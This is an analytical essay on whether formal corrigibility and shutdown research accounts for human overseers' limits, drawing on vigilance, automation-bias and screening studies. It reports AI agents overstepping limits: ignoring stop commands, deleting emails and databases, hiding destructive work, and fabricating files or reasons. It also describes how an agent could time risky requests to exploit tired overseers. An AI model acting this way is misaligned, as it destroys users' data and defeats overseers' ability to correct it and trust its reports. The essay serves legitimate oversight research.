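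As in the *Royal Majesty* case, the system changed state without a clear signal. Yue's good experience with the test inbox was accurate evidence about an agent that still had her instruction. Once the agent lost that instruction, it was in effect in a different mode, and the weeks of safe behaviour were weak evidence of how it would act. She called it a "rookie mistake", a phrase Ahmed (2026) also reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

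Mode confusion explains why she needed to stop the agent, but not why she had trouble stopping it. By then she knew that it was acting without permission, and she had to run to the host computer to end the program because her phone had no working stop control.

The case rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and it was she who concluded that the agent had lost the instruction. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Reports also differ on the damage. Windows Central says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database says only that it reportedly tried to delete them.

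### What a stop command covers

Typing "stop" and the system actually stopping are separate events, and Carey and Everitt's formal model of shutdown represents them separately. It has variables for the human's request (H), the agent's decision whether to obey (D₂) and the shutdown itself (S), which counts as a shutdown only if all sub-agents have stopped too. The model therefore allows for several outcomes after a request.

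| After the human requests shutdown | Agent's decision | Has everything shut down? |
|---|---|---|
| The stop works | Obeys | Yes |
| A sub-agent carries on | Obeys | No |
| The agent ignores the request | Disobeys | No |
| The human pulls the plug | Makes no difference | Yes |

Yue's typed messages led to the third outcome, and she then brought about the fourth. The second is the most misleading, because the agent she is talking to has stopped and may truthfully say so. Suppose an agent has started ten sub-agents, and each independently has a 99% chance of receiving and obeying the stop command. All ten will stop only about 90% of the time (0.99^10), so a screen that shows "stopped" whenever the main agent halts will be wrong about one time in ten.

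Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience rules this out, so an overseer with a perfectly obedient system would never have to check. With any other system, she needs some sign that it has shut down, and the model has no variable for what she believes about the shutdown afterwards. A screen that shows no activity is weak evidence, since it looks the same whether a sub-agent has stopped or is still working out of her sight. The pilots who failed to notice the missing symbols had a similar problem.

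Even with a reliable signal, somebody has to decide what counts as shut down. Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015 with the example of an agent halfway through constructing a building. If the agent immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. Their model assumes that programmers can already specify safe shutdown behaviour, an assumption they call unrealistic.

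Software tasks can also be left half-finished. Suppose a coding agent is moving customer records from one database to another, deleting each original once it has made a copy. If it freezes when the overseer tells it to stop, the records are split between the two databases. If it restores the old arrangement, it has to keep copying and deleting after the order to stop. On the overseer's screen, an agent restoring the records as intended could look just like one ignoring her. She might then shut it down partway through the repair, or let a disobedient agent continue because she assumes it is restoring the records.

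Separate commands for "freeze" and "undo, then stop" would make the overseer's intention clearer. They would also give her another mode to keep track of, and when she was most alarmed, she would have to remember which command did what.

### Where the comparison with cockpits is weak

Neither the pilot studies nor Yue's account measures how often people misjudge an AI agent's state. Researchers could measure this by interrupting programmers at work and comparing their answers to a few questions with the system's records. They could ask what the agent may do without permission, which sub-agents are running, and what a stop command would end. Sarter and Woods warn that halting a simulation to ask such questions can disturb the awareness being measured. They asked many of their own questions during quiet periods or after the flight.

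The danger may be smaller for AI overseers than some of the cockpit findings suggest. The Strasbourg crew could not pause the aircraft while they read the display, but a coding agent waiting for approval will usually wait as long as necessary. Stopping software is often harmless, and the user can take time to inspect files and logs. Being able to pause helps much less if the agent is already deleting data.

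In other respects, an AI agent is harder to keep track of. An autopilot has a fixed list of modes, and pilots train on them. Some agents have similar permission settings, but Yue's rule was a sentence in a conversation, and no label was sure to change when the software lost it. An agent's behaviour can also vary within a single permission setting, so the user cannot tell from the setting which command comes next.

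Unlike an autopilot, an agent can answer questions about what it is doing, but its answers don't measure its state as an instrument would. After the deletions, Yue's agent told her that it had saved the approval rule to its memory and that the mistake would not happen again, but she could not tell from that message alone whether the rule would hold. Windows Central also mentions a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit did destructive work during a 12-day experiment and then tried to hide it.

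A corrigible agent would not hide what it had done, and it would at least report a broken safety measure, arguably including a lost approval rule. But even an honest agent may be unable to detect that the rule is missing from its working record, so the warning would have to come from a part of the software that still has a copy.

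## Which safety papers use human-factors research

When Soares and colleagues introduced corrigibility in 2015, they could have drawn on decades of research about people who supervise machines, including Norman Mackworth's 1948 clock experiment and Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers of AI agents neglect this research and treat oversight as separate from the quality of the system. A critic could similarly argue that corrigibility researchers don't use the research and that it would have changed their conclusions.

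### Checking the references

| Paper | How it represents the human | Human-factors sources cited | What its result needs from the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | A probability that the programmers press the button | None | Nothing, since the theorems concern only the agent |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Someone who knows the action's value and chooses rationally, or with errors that fade as the stakes rise | None | Decisions that follow the action's value closely enough |
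| Wängberg and colleagues | Someone who knows the action's value and chooses wrongly with a given probability | None | Few enough errors to make asking worthwhile |
| Carey and Everitt | Any rule that turns information into a shutdown request | None | A request every time her information calls for one |
| *The Oversight Game* | A player who trusts or oversees, with a language model in the role in the main experiment | None in the main text | Oversight whenever the agent asks about a risky step |
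| *The Veto Variable* | A group with the capacity to intervene and some propensity to do so | One, by Langer and colleagues | Some chance that it will intervene |

Only one of these six papers cites research on how well people oversee automated systems. Some of the others draw on work outside computer science. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take three of their 13 references from economics and management research, including Steven Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975). They compare the human to a company and the robot to an employee whose incentives the company has to get right. They don't discuss how well the company can watch its employee, and they say about the human only that she typically has some opportunity to observe the robot and so can make "a somewhat informed choice".

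Wängberg and colleagues cite a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, on the need to align machines with human interests. In the same article, Wiener warned that people may be too slow to control their machines, because their criticism could arrive long after it had stopped being useful. Wängberg and colleagues also mention that people can be too slow, using stock trading as an example, but they don't cite Wiener or anyone else for this point.

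The gap is most striking in Carey and Everitt's paper, which calls its condition on the human "vigilance" but cites none of the experiments on vigilance that psychologists had been publishing for 75 years. Carey and Everitt also describe their one-step model as a snapshot of a longer interaction in which the agent could shut down at each moment. The snapshot leaves out how long the overseer has been watching unless the modeller includes it. The framework allows this, because the human's request can depend on any variable in the model, such as the number of requests she has already answered.

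*The Oversight Game* comes closer to the problem. It treats human attention as scarce, citing other AI safety papers, and applies a fixed penalty each time the agent asks and each time the human oversees. But the penalty is the same for the hundredth question as for the first, and answering many questions doesn't make the human less accurate. In the main experiment, the language model that played the human learned to oversee 99.8% of risky steps and only 2.7% of safe ones. That corresponds to a d′ of about 4.8, the sensitivity that an overseer in an earlier example needed to catch 99.9% of harmful actions while stopping only 4% of good ones. The result shows that two language models can learn to coordinate, but it is no evidence that a person could do the same job. The paper leaves tests with real overseers to future work.

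*The Veto Variable*, by Aaron Kingsley Clark, has 114 references, including the paper by Langer and colleagues on oversight as signal detection. Clark cites that paper for the point that whether human review helps is an empirical question. He then argues that a capable agent with a settled goal has an incentive to make its overseers less likely to intervene, and that this problem is "prior to any question of human attention or signal detection".

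Clark is right that the incentive would exist even with a perfectly attentive overseer. But an agent acting on it could reduce interventions by exploiting ordinary lapses of attention, without threatening or deceiving anybody. It could build up a good record, send many accurate requests and save the risky one for late in the afternoon. An auditor would find it hard to recognise this as manipulation, since a harmless agent with a lot of work to do might behave the same way. Research on attention therefore helps judge how easily an agent could act on the incentive Clark describes.

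His case also shows that a reference list is a crude measure of whether a paper uses human-factors research. *The Veto Variable* cites research on detection but uses no hit rates or false-alarm rates. Wängberg and colleagues cite no such research, yet their model can represent an overseer who approves nearly everything, because it has separate error rates for good and bad actions.

The count of citations leaves out five other proposals, whose assumptions about the human vary just as widely.

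| Proposal | How it represents the human | What its result needs from the human |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | A source of interruptions, with a limit on how often they take effect while the agent learns | Nothing for the result about learning, since the limit is built into the agent |
| Milli and colleagues | Someone who gives orders, some of them mistaken | Orders that reveal what she wants |
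| Garber and colleagues | A perfectly rational person with private information | The best possible use of that information |
| Thornley | Nobody, since shutdown simply arrives | Nothing for neutrality, but somebody must notice bad behaviour if shutdown is to be useful |
| Nayebi | Someone who decides correctly with a fixed probability | Nothing for deference, but vigilance for the human to benefit |

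### Safety research that begins with human limits

Other safety researchers have taken human error seriously, mostly in work on training and governance. The best-known early argument is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI. A system trained on people's answers to questions about their values can learn their mistakes as well as their values. Irving and Askell wanted to study those mistakes before the technology was ready, by running experiments with people in the machines' roles. In a test of debate, for example, two people would argue for opposing answers and a third would judge between them. Researchers could then find out how good the judges were, whether people who judged one subject well also judged others well, and whether training the judges helped.

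Improving debate judges addresses a different weakness from the one Mackworth studied. A debate judge is given a question to answer, whereas the overseer of an agent often has to realise that there is a question. Better judging would help the overseer understand a sign of trouble, but it would help much less with noticing one.

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose Alignment Project includes cognitive science in its research agenda and lists systematic human error among the problems to solve. Systematic errors are worse for training than random ones, whose effect a developer can reduce by collecting more judgements. If judges all prefer a fluent wrong answer, collecting more judgements only reinforces that answer in training.

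Casper and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view of current training methods in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to *The Veto Variable*, they regard sparse feedback and inconsistent, non-expert evaluators as fundamental limitations that engineering alone will not remove.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) deals with more everyday oversight, recommending human approval for some high-stakes actions and a reliable way for users to turn an agent off. It recognises that approval is of little use if the person lacks the context to understand what she is approving. Because users may not have time to read everything an agent does, the paper proposes that a second AI system monitor it. These are sensible responses to human limits, but the paper doesn't estimate how many bad actions a human reviewer would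 catch.

The International AI Safety Report is written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *The Oversight Game* explains that the 2025 edition separates active loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately subverts human commands, from passive loss of control. Passive loss of control can arise because people trust a system too much, or because its decisions become too complex or numerous for them to oversee. The 2026 edition also discusses automation bias in a chapter on risks to human autonomy.

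Corrigibility is a remedy for active loss of control. Passive loss of control could still occur with an agent that satisfies all five desiderata set out by Soares and colleagues, because none of the desiderata limits how much work the agent produces or how much its overseers rely on it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, treats the overseer most directly. It sets four conditions for an effective overseer: enough causal power over the system, access to the relevant facts, control over her own behaviour, and intentions that suit the role. These conditions are useful for sorting failures. When Summer Yue's email agent ignored her messages, she lacked causal power until she reached the host computer. Grigorev could have stopped his agent, but he didn't know what "terraform destroy" covered.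 The Uber operator in Tempe could see the road clearly and had a brake pedal, but was watching television.

A corrigible agent gives the overseer causal power, and an honest one helps her get access to the facts. Fatigue and boredom mostly affect her control over her own behaviour, which no corrigibility theorem guarantees. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory, which offers a way to measure the result, because a failure of any of the four conditions should show up as misses or needless stops.

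But Sterz and colleagues' framework gives little guidance on how to secure causal power over a system that can resist. On this problem, human-factors researchers can learn more from the formal work on shutdown than they can contribute to it. Researchers who studied cockpits didn't need to consider it, because an aircraft doesn't try to keep its pilot away from the controls.

Lawmakers have also begun to use the research. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to guard against automation bias. They add that such rules seldom address whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

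### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell, in January 2026 and uses it in training. It is the nearest thing to a corrigibility proposal in everyday use. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, generally ahead of its other values, because imperfect training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape.

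In Claude's constitution, Anthropic admits that its current systems for overseeing and correcting AI are far from ideal, and invites Claude to help improve them. It asks Claude to be open about its reasoning and anything relevant to safety. Because Claude works so quickly, it may also need to take active steps to ensure that humans can oversee its work.

Anthropic's guidance requires much more of the agent than utility indifference does, because it gives the agent a reason to slow down or to point out the one command in 50 that deserves attention. The guidance resembles Carey and Everitt's requirement that the agent keep the human vigilant, but Anthropic attaches no probability to it.

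The guidance is vague about how to balance openness against a person's limited attention. An agent could respond with longer explanations and more requests for approval, which would give a tired overseer more to skip. Anthropic would have to measure how often people caught planted faults in work that Claude had tried to make easy to oversee to know whether the guidance was working.

Claude's duty to accept correction doesn't depend on how good its overseers are. This is defensible, because an agent that could discount inattentive overseers would have to judge which ones were inattentive, and an agent with flawed values might judge badly. Anthropic presents the priority on safety as a kind of insurance against failures in training, but it protects people only if somebody discovers the failure. If people notice half of the serious flaws in time, even perfect acceptance of correction protects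 them from at most that half.

### Does a model of incentives need a realistic person?

The best defence of the formal papers is that they study the agent and a model has to leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands for a wide range of more complicated situations. They suggest that "the human" could represent all of humanity. Carey and Everitt treat the human's request as part of the agent's environment because they are studying the agent's decision. The stated aim of *The Oversight Game* is to isolate the incentives that lead an agent to defer.

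One way to test this defence is to replace the person in the model and check whether the conclusion still holds. The theorems of Soares and colleagues still hold, because utility indifference works the same way whoever is at the button. Orseau and Armstrong's result also holds, since it limits how often interruptions take effect but not what prompts them. Thornley's neutrality involves no overseer, so it is unaffected. Adding the vigilance decrement to these models would not change the results.

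In the off-switch game, replacing the person can reverse the result, because the robot's incentive to wait depends partly on how well the human performs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions are hard to model, but anyone who uses their formula to predict whether a real agent should defer needs error rates from real people.

The defence is weakest where a paper draws conclusions about what happens to people. Carey and Everitt promise "avoidance of user harm" in their abstract, but their proof establishes it only for a human who always stops the system when her information calls for it. They state this condition clearly and call it strict. Even so, readers may remember the conclusion and forget the condition. A short discussion of how far people fall short of the condition would have made that less likely.

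### Correction by institutions

A second defence is that most important corrections to AI are decisions to retrain a model, withdraw a product or change the law, rather than one person pressing a button. Companies and regulators make these decisions over weeks, with time to read logs and consult experts, so nobody has to stay attentive through a half-hour watch. Carey and Everitt suggest that a system might do better to answer to a democratic process than to a single user.

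Institutions can also use more than one reviewer. Suppose ten people review every command, each refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of safe ones. If one refusal stops a command and the reviewers' errors are independent, together they stop 77% of dangerous commands and 26% of safe ones. If they all overlook the same dangerous commands, ten reviewers catch no more than one does. Colleagues who have the same training, read the same summary and have seen the same long run of good work are unlikely to err independently.

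Organisations can grow used to warning signs. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had found on several flights that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle returned safely each time, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the seals, but managers overruled them.

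The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, the people involved examined the damage, discussed it and followed their procedures, and each decision to fly looked reasonable in light of the one before. Vigilance research would not have predicted this failure, because people had noticed the signal years earlier.

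*Challenger*'s last flight was the programme's 25th, and the 24 safe flights before it were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. A shuttle with a 12% chance of disaster on every flight would still complete 24 in a row about one time in 20. An AI company that had released 24 versions of an agent, each with some minor unauthorised behaviour and no serious harm, would have similarly weak evidence that the agent was safe.

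Organisations, like individual overseers, can respond to false alarms by demanding more evidence or ignoring the alarm. Air Inter did this when it rejected ground proximity warnings.

Commercial and political interests also affect correction by institutions. *The Veto Variable* lists liability, competitive position and political pressure among the reasons an AI company or regulator might intervene, and the same pressures can discourage intervention. Clark points out that when people have had to control other people, they have built institutions to do it, but the people being supervised have still found quiet ways to manage their supervisors.

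The defence makes studies of organisational accidents more relevant to a decision about retraining than Mackworth's clock test. The individual overseer still matters, because institutions depend on what individuals notice and record. If a company trains its next model on approvals that nobody read, that lapse of attention affects its slow decisions too.

### From pilots to programmers

A defender of the formal papers could also doubt that findings about pilots and radar operators apply to people who oversee AI. This doubt is reasonable for findings about brief signals and sudden emergencies, because a permission request stays on the screen and a programmer can usually stop to read it.

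Other differences make the programmer's position worse. Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators, follow written procedures and fly with a colleague whose job includes checking them. Most people who use a coding agent have none of these safeguards. The agent also changes with each version, so experience with an old one may mislead users.

Most of the formal papers appeared when it was fair to say that nobody had tested people with AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands have since done so. Neither study reproduces ordinary work or separates automation bias from difficulty or indifference, but they do suggest that people overseeing AI agents miss a great deal.

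Doubts about transfer apply at least as strongly to the formal models' assumptions about people. In the off-switch game, the noisily rational human approves any harmful action less than half the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the formula for this behavior for its simplicity and offered no supporting observations of people supervising robots. If Anthropic's testers are too unlike ordinary users to establish how often people approve a dangerous command, a formula based on no users can hardly establish it either. Researchers could measure this by planting commands of varying severity in ordinary work and recording how often people approve each kind. The off-switch theorem holds for any smooth response curve, so they could use the measured curve in it directly.

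## Designs that ask less of the overseer

Putting a measured response curve into the off-switch game would make its predictions more realistic, but it would not help overseers catch more dangerous commands. Designers have to change the overseer's job to do that. Most of the evidence on how to change it comes from studies of people in other jobs, such as baggage screeners and train drivers.

### Asking less often

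Some companies already limit how often their agents ask for human input. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email and declines some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. The reasoning in *Oversight Has a Capacity* is that attention is a finite resource and each request uses some of it.

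Sending the overseer fewer requests helps only if the dangerous ones are among those she still sees. Suppose a filter sends her 80% of dangerous commands and a few safe ones, and lets the rest run without her review. If she used to catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, she must now catch more than 17% of those she sees for the filter to help. She may well do so, because dangerous commands now make up a larger share of what she reads.

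*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, models how an agent and a human could learn which actions need checking. At each step, the agent either carries out its proposed action or asks about it. At the same moment, the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |
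| **Agent asks** | Action goes ahead | Human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the overseer cannot override an agent that acts without asking. They chose this restriction to represent systems in which forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

Their main guarantee is that if the agent does better by acting than by asking in some situation, the human does no worse. The proof assumes a "potential game", in which a shared quantity, Φ, captures both players' incentives:

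agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

When the agent switches from asking to acting, its extra term stays the same, so any gain it makes must come from a rise in Φ, which the human shares. Overman and Bayati also assume that the switch does not lower the human's extra term, meaning she gets no separate benefit from being asked. A switch that benefits the agent therefore cannot lower her value.

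The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the human and the agent the same reward, but then the guarantee is nearly trivial. Overman and Bayati also analyse a version in which the rewards can differ and the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down. In that version, they assume that going ahead is always worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. This excludes an agent that gains from harming her, the kind she would most need to shut down.

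The guarantee also takes the human's behaviour as given. If she has stopped checking and trusts everything, asking her lowers the agent's payoff and changes nothing, so the agent does better by acting without asking. She also does better, because she has one fewer request to dismiss. The theorem still holds in this case, even though nobody is overseeing the agent.

This neglect can be stable. If every question and check carries a penalty, the agent gains nothing by asking while the human always trusts it, and the human gains nothing by overseeing while the agent never asks. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, so does one with the least possible oversight, but they prove it stable only against changes that keep it safe.

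In the experiments, the players learned to cooperate. In a grid world with lava, unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28%. In the test with two language models, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. However, checking never failed in either experiment. The simulated human in the grid world always recognised lava, and in the language-model test, a question followed by a check always led to a safe result.

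A real overseer can look and still miss the problem. In the grid world, an unsafe action costs 50, and a question and a check cost 0.1 each. Ignoring later steps, checking is worthwhile if

p × h × 50 > 0.2

where p is the probability that the action is unsafe and h is the overseer's hit rate. With a perfect overseer, the agent should ask whenever p is above 0.4%. With one who catches 13.6% of unsafe actions, it should ask only when p is above 2.9%. The less reliable she is, the more dangerous an action has to be before a question about it is worth the cost.

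### An agent that points out problems

The agent that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes would have a reason to wake a sleeping programmer, which a utility-indifferent agent lacks. In a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*, Christiano uses the word broadly. He wants an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control.

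Christiano's agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. When she presses the off switch, it turns off because that is what she prefers. It does not need to treat the press as new evidence, as the robot in the off-switch game does, or to have the carefully balanced incentives of utility indifference. It also needs only a rough model of her to predict that she doesn't want to be lied to.

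Christiano argues that this kind of corrigibility tends to correct itself. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that she would want that idea corrected, so it helps her correct it and builds successors that do the same. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, worries that an AI could seem corrigible while less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once more capable. Christiano rejects that argument but grants that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against failures of reliability.

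A tired overseer's short-term preferences are an awkward guide for an agent, because she may want fewer interruptions at that moment. The agent could interrupt her anyway, on the grounds that she also wants to keep her database. But then it has to judge which problems deserve her attention, and it can only report the ones it recognises. Grigorev's agent, for example, announced "terraform destroy" but recommended it as the cleaner option.

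The overseer also relies on the agent's account of itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or hid failures by presenting unsupported results or fabricating files. They suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions, and assigning it an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it admits that the task can't be done. Both tests give evidence that does not depend on the agent's word, but the first requires the overseer to read the log, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

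Redesigned displays have had mixed results so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they reviewed an agent's steps in a standard, wordy display. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

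Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their study of programmers that people need help recognising when the evidence cannot support their conclusion. An agent could help by stating what its tests leave out, for instance that the code passed but no test included a refund. The programmer would then know where to look without having to trust the agent's verdict.

### Breaks and rotation

European airports limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or change tasks. The limit seems to come from laboratory research on vigilance, and studies of screeners give it only partial support. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no fall in performance over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks, although breaks did reduce distress.

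Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed working screeners at an airport for four months. Twenty-two could screen for up to an hour, and 19 kept to the usual limit. In the first group, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute, and they coped by spending less time on each. Similarly, in an earlier study that the paper cites, when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

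The screeners in the longer sessions could stop early if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about people who have to keep going. But it suggests that limiting how fast an agent can send requests may matter as much as limiting the length of a shift. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between work with and without AI, which could help preserve their skills.

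### Planted test cases

Airports deal with the rarity of real threats by adding fake ones. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and airports can measure their hit rate. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

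Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured the benefit in students who searched for rare letters on a crowded screen. In one experiment, planted targets with feedback raised the hit rate for unplanted targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed fewer trials in which the students never looked at the target.

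The benefit did not extend to targets the researchers never planted. When students searched for both T and O but every planted case contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. A company that plants only database-deleting commands might therefore make its reviewers better at catching those commands but no better at noticing that an agent has swapped a state file.

Planted cases also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The average hit rate on planted images at the airport was 88%, but if screeners learn to look for the flaws, that figure overstates how many real weapons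 they would find, and they may search less carefully for the weapons themselves.

For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors and treating a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to evaluate staff. A reviewer who fears a bad score may start refusing anything unusual, so the employer would need to count her needless refusals too.

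### Judging before seeing the answer

Another way to reduce automation bias is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, or at least before they accept it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested them on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

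Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others either decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table combines these three forcing designs and shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
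| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, without reducing their overall score. But people still did much worse on meals with wrong suggestions than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait. A wait may not be enough for rare targets, since Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the prevalence effect.

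A programmer can't decide in advance what each of 300 commands should be without doing much of the agent's work. She could do it for a few important steps. Before seeing the agent's list for a cleanup, for example, she could write down which resources it should delete. If Grigorev had done this, a command that covered the course platform would not have matched his list, though he would still have needed a display that showed what the command covered.

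### Permission that lapses

On many trains, the driver must keep showing that he is alert. An alerter sounds a warning if he has not touched the controls for a while, and applies the brakes if he ignores the warning. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Alerters* rule for US high-speed trains requires that an unacknowledged warning bring the train to a stop unless the crew intervenes.

An agent's permission to act could lapse in the same way, so that the agent would stop if its programmer fell asleep and didn't respond. Approval prompts already make the agent wait for a response, so the change would matter most for standing permissions, such as "Always Allow" and automatic approval.

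Railway experience suggests that people can renew permission without paying attention. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) studied the German version of the device in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, and presumed that a driver could operate it properly without sustained attention because its signals are regular and easy to notice. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* reports that the NTSB similarly found that actions can reset an alerter without necessarily showing continuing engagement.

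Drivers call one form of this an "alerter nap". A post on the Trains Magazine forum, citing the NTSB, links it to a 2004 collision between two freight trains at Macdona, Texas, though a forum post is weak evidence for the cause. One locomotive had an alerter, but its engineer had been fighting sleep for at least 45 minutes and its conductor was probably fully asleep. However, in a small simulator study for the Federal Railroad Administration (2024), researchers did not observe engineers becoming less responsive to repeated alerts.

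Equipment can also renew the permission without human action. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) discusses a collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, in which an automatic horn may have reset the alerter. Timing would have been a problem even without a reset at the start of the horn sequence, because the train hit another 44 seconds after the sequence ended, and at 45 miles an hour the alerter allowed 53 seconds before its warning. The regulator could not determine whether a warning would have prevented the crash.

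A shorter interval limits the damage but causes more needless stops. Suppose an overseer who is doing her job still misses 2% of renewals because she is on the phone or fetching coffee. Over an eight-hour day, she gets the following results with one agent.

| Permission lasts | Renewals per day | Needless stops per day | Longest run without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 0.16 | 1 hour |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 0.96 | 10 minutes |
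| 1 minute | 480 | 9.6 | 1 minute |

For ten agents, the middle row works out to almost ten needless stops a day. Some would leave work half-finished, and in the off-switch game, needless stops give a robot a reason to bypass its overseer. PocketOS's agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so even the shortest interval would have been too long to prevent the deletion.

Permission could instead lapse at risky points, such as when the agent moves to a new database or is about to do something irreversible. Renewal could require an answer that the overseer can't give by reflex, such as the name of the database that the next command will change. That would be better evidence of attention than a click, although each renewal would take longer.

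### Automated reviewers

A second AI system can read every command without getting bored, and Anthropic's automated check stopped many more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that do not require judgement. Checking whether a command touches a production database may not require judgement, but checking whether the database's owner wants it deleted usually does.

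Somebody still has to choose the reviewer's rules, deal with what it blocks and notice when it fails. Bainbridge raised the last of these problems when she asked who watches the alarm, and it is harder when failures are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer blocks 89% of those, as Anthropic's did, only about one in 9,000 of the actions it allows is dangerous. A person auditing the allowed actions has to read about nine times as many as before to find one failure, and each failure is an action the reviewer mistook for safe.

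Checking the blocked actions is easier, but most of them will be false alarms. If the reviewer also blocks 1% of safe actions, only about 8% of its blocks are justified, and a person handling appeals may start to overrule it automatically.

A second automated reviewer adds little if it misses the same things as the first, as a colleague with the same training might. Adding systems can also make the work harder to follow, because interactions among several models can obscure important information before a person sees the output, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

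An automated reviewer that catches most dangerous commands prevents a great deal of harm, even if the person overseeing it catches none of the rest, so none of this is a good argument for going back to human approval alone. But a company that counts that person as a second layer of protection needs evidence that she catches dangerous commands the reviewer misses.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, credit and policing. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, override their output and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to remain aware of. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the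 European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Teaching overseers about automation bias may help, since students in Skitka's experiment followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about the errors it causes. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of faults that overseers must catch, and a provider could warn them about automation bias without measuring how many they catch.

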